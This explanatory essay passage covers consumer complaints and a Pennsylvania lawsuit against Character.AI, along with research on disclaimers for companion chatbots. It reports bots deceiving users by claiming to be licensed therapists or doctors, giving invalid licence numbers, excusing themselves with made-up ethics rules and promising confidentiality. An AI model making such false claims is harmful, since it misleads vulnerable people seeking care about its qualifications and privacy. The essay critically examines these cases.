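### The complaint and the lawsuit

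In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups had asked state attorneys general, licensing boards and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Character.AI and Meta. Ben Winters, who co-wrote the January test, also signed this complaint, so the test and the complaint are not independent. The groups allege that the companies' bots deceive people about licences and confidentiality, that the companies break their own terms by allowing this, and that their warnings are inadequate.

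Those are accusations, but the complaint also includes transcripts. Character.AI's most popular therapist bot, with more than 46 million interactions, carried the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" in larger type than the warning that it wasn't one. When the testers asked for its licence number, the bot claimed that its code of ethics forbade sharing it. The exchange suggests that even a sceptical user may not easily find out the truth by asking, because the bot can answer a sensible question with a plausible excuse.

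The groups also built a trauma therapist bot and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. A tester told the bot she was glad to have found a licensed therapist and asked where it was licensed. It said North Carolina and gave a licence number, which the groups could not find in the state's register. The tester's question assumed the bot had a licence, as a hopeful patient's might, and the description did not prevent the false claim.

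Pennsylvania took a similar complaint to court on May 1, 2026. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State alleges that an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a chatbot named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess him for medication, she replied that it was "within my remit as a Doctor". She also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave a licence number that the state says is invalid.

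The state accuses the company of practising medicine unlawfully, and the Shapiro Administration announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction. The law the state relies on does not require proof that anyone was injured, so a court could rule against Character.AI without deciding whether any user believed Emilie. The petition's account of the chat does not mention which warnings the investigator saw, and he was looking for violations, so he is no better a guide to ordinary users than Hengesbach.

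Character.AI would not comment on the lawsuit but pointed to its disclaimers (Levy, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*). In the statement carried by Michigan Public (2026), it called its warnings against relying on characters for professional advice "robust".

This defence has some merit. "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a scene, and an adult who picks that scene with a warning in view is partly responsible for how he takes it. Kindroid, a rival site, made the case more fully to Jaxon White (2026) in the Spotlight PA news report *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*. The company said its model makes up licence numbers to fit the role.

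That explains where the numbers come from, but it does not show that users know they are invented. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she was not convinced disclaimers get through to users, since people take their symptoms to AI models much as they take them to Google. She was giving an expert opinion, not citing data. The company also gave no data in these statements on how its users interpret the notice, although it could find out far more easily than a consumer group could.

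No ruling in the Pennsylvania case was publicly known by early December 2026. Some of the argument has moved to bankruptcy court. On October 14, two days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general submitted a notice raising concerns about its safety and privacy practices, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Illinois says the states' investigation identified "potential" violations, which is short of a finding that the company broke the law. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania signed the notice, which reserves the states' right to object to a sale but does not yet object to one.

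By late November, state attorneys general were trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning users' chat histories (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat histories*). A person who had believed a therapist bot's promise of confidentiality would now have good reason to regret it. The permanent warning to "treat everything it says as fiction" would have helped only if the user had understood that it covered that promise.

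### Users who already know

A notice that a bot is not human can correct only people who think it is human, and many users don't think that. *Beyond humanism* (2024), an article on companion chatbots, observes that people who know they are typing to a computer can still feel they are talking to "someone".

Sewell Setzer may have been one of them. The New York Times reported that he knew no human was writing Dany's messages, but his mother alleges that he was too young to understand that the bot was not real. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* also suggests that he believed the bot was real, but it dates his first chats to October 2024, months after his death, so it should carry little weight. He did not need a disclaimer if the newspaper is right, and small print would have done little to help him if his mother is right. He died before the company strengthened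 the notice, so his case cannot show whether the newer one works.

Lawmakers have mostly relied on reminders. New York and California require chatbots to tell users regularly that they are not human, and Pennsylvania's governor wants a similar rule. Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue against this approach in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, a February 2026 opinion paper in Trends in Cognitive Sciences.

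UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* disputes the laws' assumption that people grow attached to chatbots because they forget what they are talking to. It says several studies show that people in relationships with chatbots know what their companions are and form strong attachments anyway. Knowing may even strengthen the attachment, because people confide in a chatbot that won't tease them or spread gossip around a school, and confiding tends to make them feel closer to it.

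Reminders might also hurt. Some users take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is not a person, so reminding a lonely user of this could make the loneliness worse. Campos-Castillo warns that, in the most extreme case, a reminder that the companion is out of reach in this reality could encourage thoughts of leaving it. She points to the final message of a youth who died by suicide. She does not name the youth, who seems to be Setzer.

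WUWM, Milwaukee's public radio station, reports a further worry that reminding people a bot is artificial may lead them to disclose more intimate things, without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer. On Character.AI, the bots' false promises of confidentiality could make this worse. A user might open up because no human is listening, and feel safe because the bot has promised to keep the secret.

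The paper gives good reasons to doubt that reminders reduce attachment. Its case that they cause harm is more speculative, and the researchers say the danger probably depends on the conversation. According to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, the pair want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. Their argument is about interrupting people who knowingly chose a chatbot for company. Truthfully answering a user who has just asked whether the therapist is real is different, and they don't recommend a false answer.

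The research adds to the doubts about White's prediction on attachment, but it does not weaken his complaint about bogus professional help. A person may know that a bot is software and still believe that it is qualified, or that its promise of secrecy binds the company. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that people with mental illness may not understand what a chatbot cannot do for them, such as provide care in a crisis. A disclaimer that the bot is "not a real person" does not explain those limits.

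White's critics are right that the warning was there and that many users did not need it. But their argument depends on the warning working for people who came for help, and nobody has shown that it does. It would be safer for the bot itself to answer truthfully, and other companies' products suggest that this is feasible. Spotlight PA found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim medical licences under the conditions in which bots on five role-play and companion sites did. Even Replika, one of those five, first said that it could not give advice and suggested a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor.
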